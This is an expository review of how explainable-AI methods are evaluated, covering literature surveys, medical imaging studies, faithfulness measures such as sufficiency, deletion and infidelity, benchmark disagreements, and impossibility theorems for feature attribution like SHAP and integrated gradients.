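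### New methods and claims of faithfulness

The language model also classified 77% of the 617 papers as mainly proposing a new method, while only 11% claim to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. About 20% are mainly about theory, but when Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely, they found that the theory usually concerned something peripheral. They conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve.

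One objection is that deep learning also produced working methods before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could check whether a new network predicted more accurately, and that explainability has no such signal. Their reply seems right. In 74% of the papers, researchers compare their work with existing methods, but if each team chooses its own measure, the results cannot be combined into a ranking. About 17% of the papers, or roughly 100, propose a new measure.

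In 56% of the papers, the authors claim to test faithfulness, which makes it by far the most common kind of evaluation. In 2020, coherence and output-completeness came first. The field might have changed since then, but the two counts also measure slightly different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues recorded what authors claim to test and deliberately did not ask the language model whether the tests were sound. Nauta and colleagues classified each measure by what it measures. Some tests that authors now call faithfulness tests, such as checking whether the model's decision changes when the important features are removed, would fall under output-completeness in their classification.

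The tests also differ. Researchers may scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes, alter the input and watch the output, or remove features and retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some of these tests and fail others. The 56% therefore doesn't measure how many papers have explanations known to be faithful, or even how many tested one particular property.

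To test the language model, the team checked 25 of its more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for features that few papers have. If the model got 12% of its answers wrong on every question, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none of them had one.

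Errors are probably not spread evenly, since it is fairly easy to tell whether the authors ran a user study. The share of papers with user studies was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences, which is somewhat reassuring. The share with formal definitions ranged from 7% to 16%, and what counts as one is more a matter of opinion, so the 11% figure for formal definitions is less reliable.

### Medical papers

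Counting papers within a single application avoids some of these problems because the papers have more in common. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. In 178 of them (48%), the researchers reported no validation of the explanations.

Of the 193 that did report some validation, 104 relied on experts or users. Typically, radiologists or other clinicians judged whether an explanation agreed with their own reasoning. Eight checked explanations against clinical or biological knowledge, and 10 used quantitative measures. Another 74 used a mixture, most often expert feedback together with some other kind of check. (A few studies fall into more than one group.)

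Ten out of 371 is less than 3%, compared with the 58% that Nauta and colleagues found at computer science conferences. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some of the 74 mixed studies also used quantitative measures. But Fotopoulos and colleagues found that the measures in the quantitative group mostly assessed the model's predictions rather than its explanations. A common one was the area under the curve, which measures how well a model separates, say, malignant from benign tumours. A model can separate them very well even when its heatmaps are wrong.

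Medical researchers seem more likely than machine learning researchers to show explanations to an expert and less likely to check them against the model. This is understandable in a hospital, where experts are nearby and their acceptance determines whether anyone uses the system. But a radiologist who approves of a heatmap because it marks the tumour has judged only its plausibility.

The share of studies reporting validation also varied with the type of scan, from 77% for mammography and 72% for ultrasound to 45% for CT and 43% for MRI. No whole number of studies out of the final 46 on mammography or 63 on ultrasound gives the first two figures, so the percentages may come from an earlier, smaller version of the review. The underlying work would also be hard to check, because only 65 of the 371 teams shared their code.

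Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues looked more closely at studies in which medical professionals evaluated the explanations, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (2025). They screened 4,044 papers from 2018 to 2023 and kept 42. The search terms were broad and many results were unrelated to the subject, so the excluded papers don't all lack an evaluation. For each study they recorded details including the number of participants, the exact wording of the questions, and whether the clinicians made decisions about patients' data or only gave their opinion of the system.

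Reports of these studies often left out basic facts, including what participants saw on screen, whether they were paid and where the study took place. Few researchers tested whether their results were statistically significant, and Babakov and colleagues say this led to overly optimistic conclusions. Many assessed an explanation without comparing it with another explanation or with no explanation. If 80% of doctors in such a study call a heatmap useful, readers cannot tell whether the doctors would have said the same about a different heatmap.

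The questions were often imprecise, and Babakov and colleagues found too many differently worded questions with much the same purpose. They had to build their list of quality properties partly from the questions because existing lists, including Co-12, did not match what researchers were asking. A score for "usefulness" in one hospital's study is therefore hard to compare with a score for "clinical relevance" in another's, even when both teams asked doctors about heatmaps.

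### What researchers do in their own projects

Published papers may not reflect what people do when they use explanations in their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues also sent out a questionnaire and analysed the answers of 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods in a recent project. They describe the respondents as researchers and practitioners, but 24 worked in academia and only six in industry.

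When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 15 respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had used sanity checks from their own field, 12 had used a quantitative measure and 4 had run a user study (respondents could give several answers). Eight had not checked. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be correct because the explanations matched what they already believed, which confuses plausibility with faithfulness.

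Fifteen of the 34 people said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. This and explaining the results to end users were the two most common difficulties. Quality also had little to do with their choice of method. Eighteen chose one because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted 16 techniques among the people who used feature attribution.

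Yet most respondents were satisfied. Fifteen said the explanations had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood. But the explanations may really have helped, perhaps by prompting people to look at their data again. The questionnaire recorded only the respondents' impressions, so it can't show whether they did.

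Moshkovitz and colleagues say that practitioners ignore the existing measures because nobody has shown that the measures matter for real work. That may be true, but none of the questions were about why people had not used a measure. Practitioners may instead have been unable to find one, since even Dembinsky and colleagues had trouble finding measures by keyword.

As a remedy, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded" measures. Researchers would choose a task, such as finding errors in a model, and test whether people do it better with more stable explanations, rather than assume that stability is always good. If they do, researchers could measure stability instead of running human experiments on that task. This is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended in 2017. It means giving up on a universal scale, because a measure that predicts how well people debug a model may not predict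 how well they make loan decisions.

### A card for each measure

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose better documentation, a more modest remedy that takes much less work. They collected five recurring problems from eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. Researchers introduce measures without saying which property they are meant to measure, and report scores without the conditions under which they are valid. Few test how sensitive a new measure is to small choices in its set-up. Researchers rarely mention or try to interpret disagreements between measures, and some measures have no available code.

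Their solution is a one-page form, the XAI Evaluation Card, for anyone who proposes a new measure. It is modelled on model cards, the short documents in which developers describe what an AI model does and how well. The form covers the target property, the level of evaluation (in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme), the assumptions behind the measure, the evidence that it works and how it relates to other measures. Two of the more useful fields are for describing how a method could get a good score without deserving it and when the measure is known to fail.

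Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in an example for the deletion score, a popular measure for heatmaps. To calculate it, a researcher masks an image's pixels, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the model does rely on the pixels masked first, confidence falls early and the area is small.

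According to the completed card, the score depends heavily on what replaces the masked pixels, such as black or something more realistic. A heatmap could score well undeservedly if removing the pixels it highlights makes the image look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses. A good heatmap could also score badly if the model can get the same information from pixels still visible. Gipiškis and Kurasova recommend against using the score on its own. Someone who read this card before comparing two deletion scores would at least know to ask how each team masked its images.

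The example also shows that the form lacks needed fields. Gipiškis and Kurasova write that a method could get a "high" score when masking makes confidence drop, and an "artificially low" one when redundant pixels keep confidence up. The area itself would be low in the first case and high in the second. They may be using "high" to mean "good", but the form has no field for the formula, the range of possible scores or which end of the range is better. Someone comparing two papers would need this information first.

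A second limitation is that the card accompanies papers that introduce a measure, while many researchers use existing ones. One team could mask with black pixels and another with blurred ones, and neither would have to fill in a card. Adoption is also uncertain. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops, adding the card to existing conference checklists, and letting language models draft the factual fields while authors write those that need judgement.

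They call the card a minimal standard and acknowledge that it does not settle which properties an explanation should have. It also does not show whether "faithfulness" in one paper is the same property as "fidelity" in another. But authors have to cite the definition they used, so readers can compare the two definitions, which most papers do not currently make possible.

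## Measures that change the input and watch the output

The deletion score is one of many measures that work in much the same way. A researcher removes or alters part of the input, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. These measures are easy to run because they need neither participants nor an answer key, but they can only test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour, not to its reasoning.

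### Six formulas

Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer on input x, such as the probability of "negative" for a film review. Researchers hold that answer fixed when they alter the review, so s is still the probability of "negative" even if the model now favors "positive". R is a rationale. A feature attribution gives each feature j a score φⱼ, and Sₖ is the set of the k highest-scoring features.

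| Measure | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | s(x) − s(only R) | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | s(x) − s(without R) | Higher |
| Deletion | Area under the curve of s(without Sₖ) as k rises | Lower |
| Insertion | Area under the curve of s(only Sₖ) as k rises | Higher |
| Infidelity | Average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over changes I | Lower |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation, over random sets S, between the sum of φⱼ in S and s(x) − s(without S) | Higher |

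DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models that give rationales. Sufficiency is how far the model's score falls when it sees only the rationale. A low value is good, despite the name, because the score hardly falls if the rationale contains what the model needed. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the model sees everything except the rationale. A big fall suggests that the model needed those words. Researchers can also apply both formulas to a feature attribution by treating its top features as the rationale. *ERASER* averages the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

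The deletion and insertion curves extend these tests to rationales of every size. The insertion test reverses the deletion test, so researchers start from a blank or blurred input and restore the features, most important first. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is related to the deletion score, averages the drop s(x) − s(without Sₖ) over the steps, so a higher AOPC is better.

These measures use only the order of the features, whereas infidelity and faithfulness correlation also use the size of the scores. To measure infidelity, a researcher makes random changes I to the input. The product φ·I, which is the sum of each feature's importance score times the change in that feature, is the explanation's prediction of the change in output. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction. Faithfulness correlation is less strict because the scores only have to rise and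 fall with the real changes. Doubling every score would not change the correlation but could greatly increase infidelity.

### One model, three features

These measures can conflict. Suppose a model scores a review containing three informative words, a, b and c, and someone has recorded its score for every combination of them.

| Words present | None | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
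| Score | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

One explanation gives a as the reason for the output, and another gives b. For a, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For b, sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. So a is much better on sufficiency and b on comprehensiveness.

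The word a is almost enough by itself, but removing it has little effect because b and c together are almost enough too. Removing b lowers the score more, even though b scores low by itself, because a and c together score only 0.4.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide credit for a model's score among the words in its input. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. SHAP estimates these values for AI models.

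| Order of arrival | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| b, a, c | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| c, a, b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.325** | **0.025** |

The three values add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with all the words and the score with none. They rank the words in the order a, b, c. Sufficiency gives the same ranking (0.05, 0.7 and 0.8), but comprehensiveness puts b ahead of a. The match with sufficiency is a coincidence, and the two rankings would differ for some other models.

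The curves conflict in the same way. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, removing the words in the order a, b, c gives a deletion area of 0.47, while the order b, a, c gives a better score of 0.33. For insertion, the order a, b, c is better, with an area of 0.75 against 0.53.

Changing one setting of a single measure can also change which of two explanations scores better. "Leave-one-out" scores, an alternative to the Shapley values, measure how much the output drops when only one word is missing. They are 0.1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The next table compares them with the Shapley values, counting a word as 1 when present and 0 when missing.

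| Measure and setting | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one word at a time | 0.051 | 0 |
| Infidelity, removing two words at a time | 0.047 | 0.201 |
| Faithfulness correlation, one word | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness correlation, two words | 0.81 | −0.21 |

The leave-one-out scores are perfect when the test removes one word at a time, because they were calculated the same way. When the test removes two words, they do far worse than the Shapley values. A paper that reports "infidelity" without saying what the test removed therefore omits a detail that can determine which method scores best.

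### What replaces the missing part

Most models need an input of a fixed size, so researchers can't cut pixels out of a photograph. They have to replace the pixels with a baseline value, such as black, grey, the average colour or a blurred copy.

The baseline can distort the score by failing to remove the information. If the bird in the photograph is a crow, painting its pixels black removes very little, so a heatmap that correctly marks the crow will look unfaithful. The altered input may also look so unnatural that it confuses the model, as Gipiškis and Kurasova warn on their sample card, and the score then falls regardless of the explanation.

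Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to choose baseline values systematically in *DocXEval*. They evaluated explanations of models that read scanned documents. These models may use the words, their order, the page layout and an image of the page. Each of these needs its own baseline, so the researchers tried combinations of candidates, such as a grey average image or the special token that language models use for a hidden word. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the input at random and measured how much the model's performance fell. They chose the baselines that reduced performance the least, reasoning that every baseline removes information, so any extra drop probably comes from the unnatural input.

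This is better than picking a baseline out of habit, but a baseline might do little harm because it leaves some of the information in place, as black does for the crow. Testing the model's accuracy can't distinguish a natural-looking replacement from an incomplete removal.

The benchmark also used the same baselines for the explanations and the tests. Feature ablation, one of its 13 explanation methods, replaces a part of the input with its baseline and reports the drop in output. The faithfulness estimate, one of its measures, replaces a part of the input with the same baseline and checks whether the drop matches the reported score. As expected, feature ablation did very well on this measure, just as the leave-one-out scores did in the three-word example. So did occlusion, which is similar but covers the input with a sliding window. Saifullah and colleagues conclude that occlusion is the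 most faithful method overall. That may be right, but this measure favoured occlusion from the start.

### Retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test that avoids unfamiliar inputs. ROAR ("remove and retrain") replaces, in every training and test image, the pixels that an explanation method scores highest, and then trains a new model on the altered images. Because the new model was trained on such images, a large fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels carried information that the remaining ones lack.

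Many popular methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. Only certain methods that combine heatmaps from many noisy copies of an image did better.

But the retrained model is not the one the heatmaps were meant to explain. The flawed bird classifier, for example, relies on the branch. If researchers remove the branches and retrain, the new model will learn to recognise birds instead, and its accuracy will barely fall. The heatmap that marks the branch will then get a poor score, even though it is faithful to the original model. A heatmap that wrongly marks the bird could easily score better, because the bird is the better clue.

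ROAR therefore measures how well a method finds information that is useful for the task, which depends partly on the data. It doesn't show what the original model relied on. Retraining also doesn't fully solve the problem of incomplete removal. If the missing pixels form the outline of a bird, the new model can learn to recognise the outline.

### Disagreement between methods and between measures

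The measure someone uses to choose between explanation methods matters more when the methods disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared popular feature attribution methods on the same predictions and found that the methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. The data scientists they consulted tended to settle such conflicts with ad hoc rules.

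More recently, Saifullah and colleagues took the top 10% of features from each explanation in their benchmark and counted how many came from the page image rather than from the text or layout. For one model that sorts scanned documents by type, the image supplied 18% of the top features under integrated gradients, 59% under occlusion, and 83% under the model's raw attention weights. (Raw attention can't score layout and word position separately, so its figure is not quite comparable.) These three methods performed best overall in the benchmark, yet someone using them to decide whether the model needs the image would reach very different conclusions depending on the method.

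Measures of heatmap fidelity also disagree with one another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) evaluated these measures using reliability tests from psychometrics, where researchers use them to check whether the questions in a personality test measure the same trait. They found the measures too inconsistent to give trustworthy rankings of explanation methods. Small differences in how researchers calculated a measure also significantly affected the result.

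Klein and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison, called LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. They applied 17 explanation methods and 20 measures to several models for images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. They too warn of a high risk that conflicting measures will produce unreliable rankings, and advise against relying on only one or a few measures.

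Saifullah and colleagues found considerably more agreement. They used 17 measures on four models and eight data sets, ranked the explanation methods by each measure, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Five faithfulness measures correlated strongly with each other: AOPC, the faithfulness estimate, faithfulness correlation, a version of sufficiency, and the area between two deletion curves (one deletes the most important features first, and the other deletes the least important first). A sixth, sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with them, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others.

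Some of this agreement comes from the design. The five measures all remove the same groups of words and image patches and replace them with the same baselines, and two of them use the same deletion curves. If the baselines are misleading, they will bias all five measures in a similar way. Agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of formula, but it can't show that the formulas measure faithfulness.

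Sensitivity-N and infidelity use nearly the same formula, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change in output. For sensitivity-N, Saifullah and colleagues removed random groups of features. For infidelity, they replaced the input with a noisy baseline and used the raw scores instead of the grouped ones. One measure agreed moderately well with the remaining faithfulness measures, while the other gave nearly identical scores to almost every explanation method.

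Monotonicity is 1 if the model's score rises at every step as features are added back to the input, from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. It failed because any small dip in the score makes it 0, and it was 0 most of the time.

### Whether rankings carry over

A developer can rely on someone else's benchmark to choose an explanation method only if the ranking holds for other models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested this for image classifiers by applying 13 explanation methods to 1,000 photographs and eight models. One model was a convolutional network, an older design that analyses an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other seven were varieties of vision transformer, which split an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them.

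They ranked the methods on each model. The average correlation between any two models' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between the convolutional network and one of the newest transformer designs, it was only 0.17. These correlations come from a localisation test called the Pointing Game, which records whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. Because the test measures location, it gives only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

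The test is also easy to pass. The objects are large and mostly central, so even a random pixel lands in the box about 60% of the time. GradCAM, the method in the bird example, had a perfect score on a model called Swin-B, but scored 0.51 when the researchers instead measured how much of the heatmap fell within the object's exact outline.

Nishankar and colleagues also report a statistical test for each of their measures, and readers can calculate each measure's average correlation from the results with simple arithmetic.

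| Measure | Average correlation between the rankings on two models |
|---|---|
| Sparseness (how concentrated the heatmap is) | 0.74 |
| Stability under small changes to the input | 0.38 |
| Pointing Game | 0.35 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness correlation | −0.02 |

Rankings by faithfulness carried over between models even less well than rankings by localisation. GradCAM's faithfulness estimate was the highest of any method on the convolutional network, at 0.229, but negative on three of the transformers. Rankings by sparseness carried over best, but Nishankar and colleagues point out that sparseness partly reflects how coarse a method's heatmaps are. For example, LIME scores whole patches of an image, so its heatmaps look concentrated on any model.

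The models ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences in size may explain some of these results. The low correlations for the faithfulness measures could also mean that the measures were too noisy to produce a stable ranking on any model.

Rankings seem to carry over better between tasks. In the document benchmark, Saifullah and colleagues compared explanation methods on sorting documents by type, labelling words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page. The rankings of the methods and the pattern of agreement between measures were both broadly consistent across the three tasks. But the models were all transformers, the data were all documents, and question answering had only one data set.

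Less can be said about how the type of data affects rankings. Nishankar and colleagues used only photographs, and Saifullah and colleagues used only documents. The two teams also used different models, measures and settings, so any of these could explain a difference between their rankings. LATEC covers several types of data, but where measures conflict, whether a ranking for images also holds for point clouds may depend on the measure.

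### What the toolkits leave open

Software toolkits are supposed to reduce these differences. Quantus supplies code for dozens of measures, so two teams that report faithfulness correlation can at least run the same program. OpenXAI, which Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, also supplies data sets, trained models and public leaderboards.

People who use a toolkit often rely on its choice of measures, which can affect their results. One of OpenXAI's faithfulness measures, the prediction gap on important features, adds random noise to the top features and records how much the output moves in either direction. Comprehensiveness counts only a fall in the score. A feature that counts against the model's answer could therefore do well on OpenXAI's measure and badly on comprehensiveness.

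Users still have to choose many settings, including the baseline, how much of the input to remove, how many random samples to take and how to rescale the heatmaps. The two 2026 benchmarks show that results can then differ. Saifullah and colleagues found that faithfulness correlation agreed strongly with other measures, while Nishankar and colleagues found that it did not separate the methods (p = 0.57, so the data are consistent with all the methods being equally good).

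The two studies used very different settings. Saifullah and colleagues removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the words and image patches and took 200 random samples for each explanation. Nishankar and colleagues kept Quantus's default of removing 224 pixels at a time, which is less than 0.5% of an image's 50,176 pixels. They also took only 20 samples per image instead of the default 100, to save computing time. Removing so few scattered pixels will rarely change a model's output much.

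Twenty samples are also too few. If the importance scores were unrelated to the output, a correlation calculated from 20 samples would still typically differ from zero by about 0.23 by chance. Nishankar and colleagues report a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 from image to image. Chance can't explain everything, because chance differences should nearly cancel out over 1,000 images, and some methods still averaged as much as 0.085 on a particular model, although those averages followed no consistent pattern.

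Nishankar and colleagues also converted every importance score to a positive number. This treats pixels that count against the answer the same as pixels that count for it, which probably weakened the correlation further. They limit their conclusion to this configuration, and the result does not show that faithfulness correlation always fails.

Measures with the same name can also have different formulas. DeYoung and colleagues proposed a measure called "sufficiency", but Saifullah and colleagues use the name for a different one. They restore features in order of importance and take the area under the resulting curve, so their measure is a kind of insertion score. They say that lower is better, as for the original, although a better explanation should give a larger area under a plain insertion curve. Presumably their curve shows how far the score still falls short.

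### An incomplete requirement or an inaccurate measurement

Better experiments could reduce the measurement problems caused by noise, poor baselines and badly chosen settings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures would still give conflicting results, because the term "faithfulness" does not specify what an explanation claims.

One paper describes each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. It rewrites eight existing measures in this form and finds that they test three kinds of claim. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the importance scores track changes in the output. Comprehensiveness and AOPC test whether disturbing the named features lowers the model's score. Sufficiency and insertion test whether the named features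 are enough to keep that score high.

The rationale "because of a" can mean that the model needed a or that a was enough, and it doesn't specify which claim to test. In the three-word example, the first claim is mostly false and the second is almost true. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask which claim fits the use of the explanation, rather than look for one correct measure. They do this for the reasons that American lenders give to refused applicants. Similarly, in Gipiškis and Kurasova's sample card, deletion takes priority over insertion when the two conflict and someone needs to know which features the model can't do without, as in a safety audit.

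The argument that measurement error can't fully explain the conflict between measures seems right, because the measures conflict in the three-word example even though every score is exact. Shanklin and colleagues find the same kind of conflict in a four-feature model where adding a feature never lowers the score. They compare three explanations of the same output, and infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different one first. Their case avoids a possible objection to the three-word example, which is that it is odd for adding c to a to lower the score from 0.85 to 0.4.

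This proves that such conflicts can happen, but not that they are common. In the document benchmark, AOPC and the insertion-like version of sufficiency ranked explanation methods similarly, although they test different claims. Averaging over many documents may hide conflicts about individual ones. The difference between the claims could therefore matter a lot for one applicant's refusal letter, but much less when a company is choosing an explanation method.

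Measurement error also accounts for some of the disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues' faithfulness correlations were very noisy, and a monotonicity score that is nearly always 0 can't rank anything. Repeating a test with many more samples would help distinguish measurement error from a conflict between "needed" and "enough", because only disagreement caused by too few samples should shrink.

Baseline values are harder to classify. Two researchers might agree to test whether the model needed the bird, but one paints it black and the other blurs it. They could be measuring the same thing with different errors, or answering slightly different questions. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that either can be true, depending on the setting and the method. This matters because the choice of baseline is one of the main reasons that scores from different papers don't match.

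They also argue that the measures don't reflect rival concepts of faithfulness, since all eight score an explanation by the model's outputs on particular inputs. This is less convincing, because their framework covers only measures that work this way. ROAR falls outside it because it changes the model. A test of whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation would also fall outside it, and people who want that kind of test disagree about what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures of this type, applied to feature attributions and rationales. Within those limits, two faithfulness scores are comparable only if they test the same claim, use the same kind of altered inputs, and combine the results in the same way.

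## What mathematics shows about feature attribution

When an explanation method scores badly in an experiment, the cause may be the method or the baseline values and settings. A proof avoids that ambiguity, though it holds only under its assumptions. Most of the results below concern what someone could correctly infer about a model from its importance scores alone.

### Opposite behaviour behind the same score

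Suppose a loan applicant earns €40,000, and an explanation method compares her with a baseline applicant who earns €20,000. The table shows four models the lender might use. Each uses only income as its input, and its output changes linearly from one column to the next.

| Model | €20,000 | €30,000 | €40,000 | €50,000 | Importance of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
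| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both calculate the importance of income as the output at €40,000 minus the output at €20,000. Models A, B and C therefore get the same score, but a small raise would help the applicant under A, hurt her under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D agree at every income from €30,000 to €50,000, yet income scores 0.2 for one and 0 for the other.

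*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the actual input minus its average output over the baseline, which can be one input or many. It is linear if, for any model that adds together a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

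Completeness alone determines the scores in the table, because there is only one feature. Linearity extends the example to larger models. If the lender's model also receives the applicant's age but ignores it, age must score 0 and income must still score 0.2.

Suppose someone sees only the importance scores and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". They have some probability of answering "rises" when the output rises, and some probability of answering "falls" when it falls. The theorem shows that for a complete and linear method, these two probabilities, each taken for the least favourable model, can't add up to more than 1. Ignoring the scores and flipping a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

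The proof works the same way as the table. It keeps the model's behavior fixed in a region around the input and changes it further away until the average over the baseline gives any chosen score. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore be given the same score, so nobody can tell them apart by their scores. This requires a baseline that includes inputs outside that region and a class of possible models that includes the altered ones. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

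The theorem doesn't cover some models and questions. If the lender requires that the output never fall as income rises, model B is impossible. For a linear model, one can work out how the output changes from the scores and the baseline together. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, since it is positive for A, negative for B and zero for C at €40,000. The gradient isn't a complete method, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

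Anyone who can run the model can also try other inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a watermark of 10 pixels. The test would never give a false alarm and would detect a real response more than 90% of the time, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is impractical for whole photographs.

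### Several methods, several neighbourhoods

The gradient and integrated gradients disagree about models B, C and D partly because they describe different regions of the input. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all do a version of what LIME does, which is to fit a linear model to the original model on altered copies of the input (the "neighbourhood"). The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what the linear model has to match.

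| Methods | How the input varies | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate SHAP), occlusion | Some features are replaced by zero | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Random noise on every feature | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad, plain gradient | Random noise on every feature, vanishingly small for the plain gradient | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | The whole input shrinks towards zero, but only slightly for gradient × input | Slopes |

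For a model with one feature and the output x², the gradient at x = 1 is 2, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 1, and neither number is a mistake. A line of slope 2 through the point at x = 1 predicts 1.2 at x = 1.1, close to the true 1.21, but it predicts −1 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. A line of slope 1 through the same point is exact at x = 0 but less accurate at x = 1.1.

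Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple type could achieve. This is because every such simple model differs from the original by at least d at some point, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that point. For example, every straight line differs from x² by at least 0.5 somewhere between x = −1 and x = 1.

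This result is weaker than it may sound, because the second neighbourhood can be one that nobody cares about. If the application determines which changes to the input matter, there is a best linear approximation for those changes, and Han and colleagues recommend choosing the method accordingly. In practice, few people looking at a heatmap could say which neighbourhood they had in mind. The result also does not cover some well-known methods, including GradCAM.

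When the original model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. But the methods don't all give the same number. With a weight of 3 and an input of 2, the gradient is 3, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 6.

Han and colleagues also ran perturbation tests on models of life expectancy and credit risk. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The choice of test favored the leave-one-out scores in the three-word example in the same way.

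### How much simplicity helps

Neither theorem applies when the model is simple enough. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) conjecture that explanation methods in general are informative only for simple models, and prove this for several methods. They start with all the models that would have made the same prediction, then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random data.

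By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Knowing the slope at one point rules out many functions, but the remaining ones can take any values elsewhere. SHAP is also uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Gradients become informative when there are limits on how steep and how curved the model can be, and SHAP becomes informative when the trees are shallow. A developer could also provide an explanation that holds throughout a region around the input instead of at a single point.

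Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that current post-hoc explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. A loan applicant who learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved with an income of £45,000 has learned something true that she can act on, even if it reveals little about the rest of the model. Their definition of a meaningful explanation is better suited to an auditor who wants to understand the whole model than to an applicant with one question.

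Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a data set and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a model whose output depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's effect on its SHAP value.

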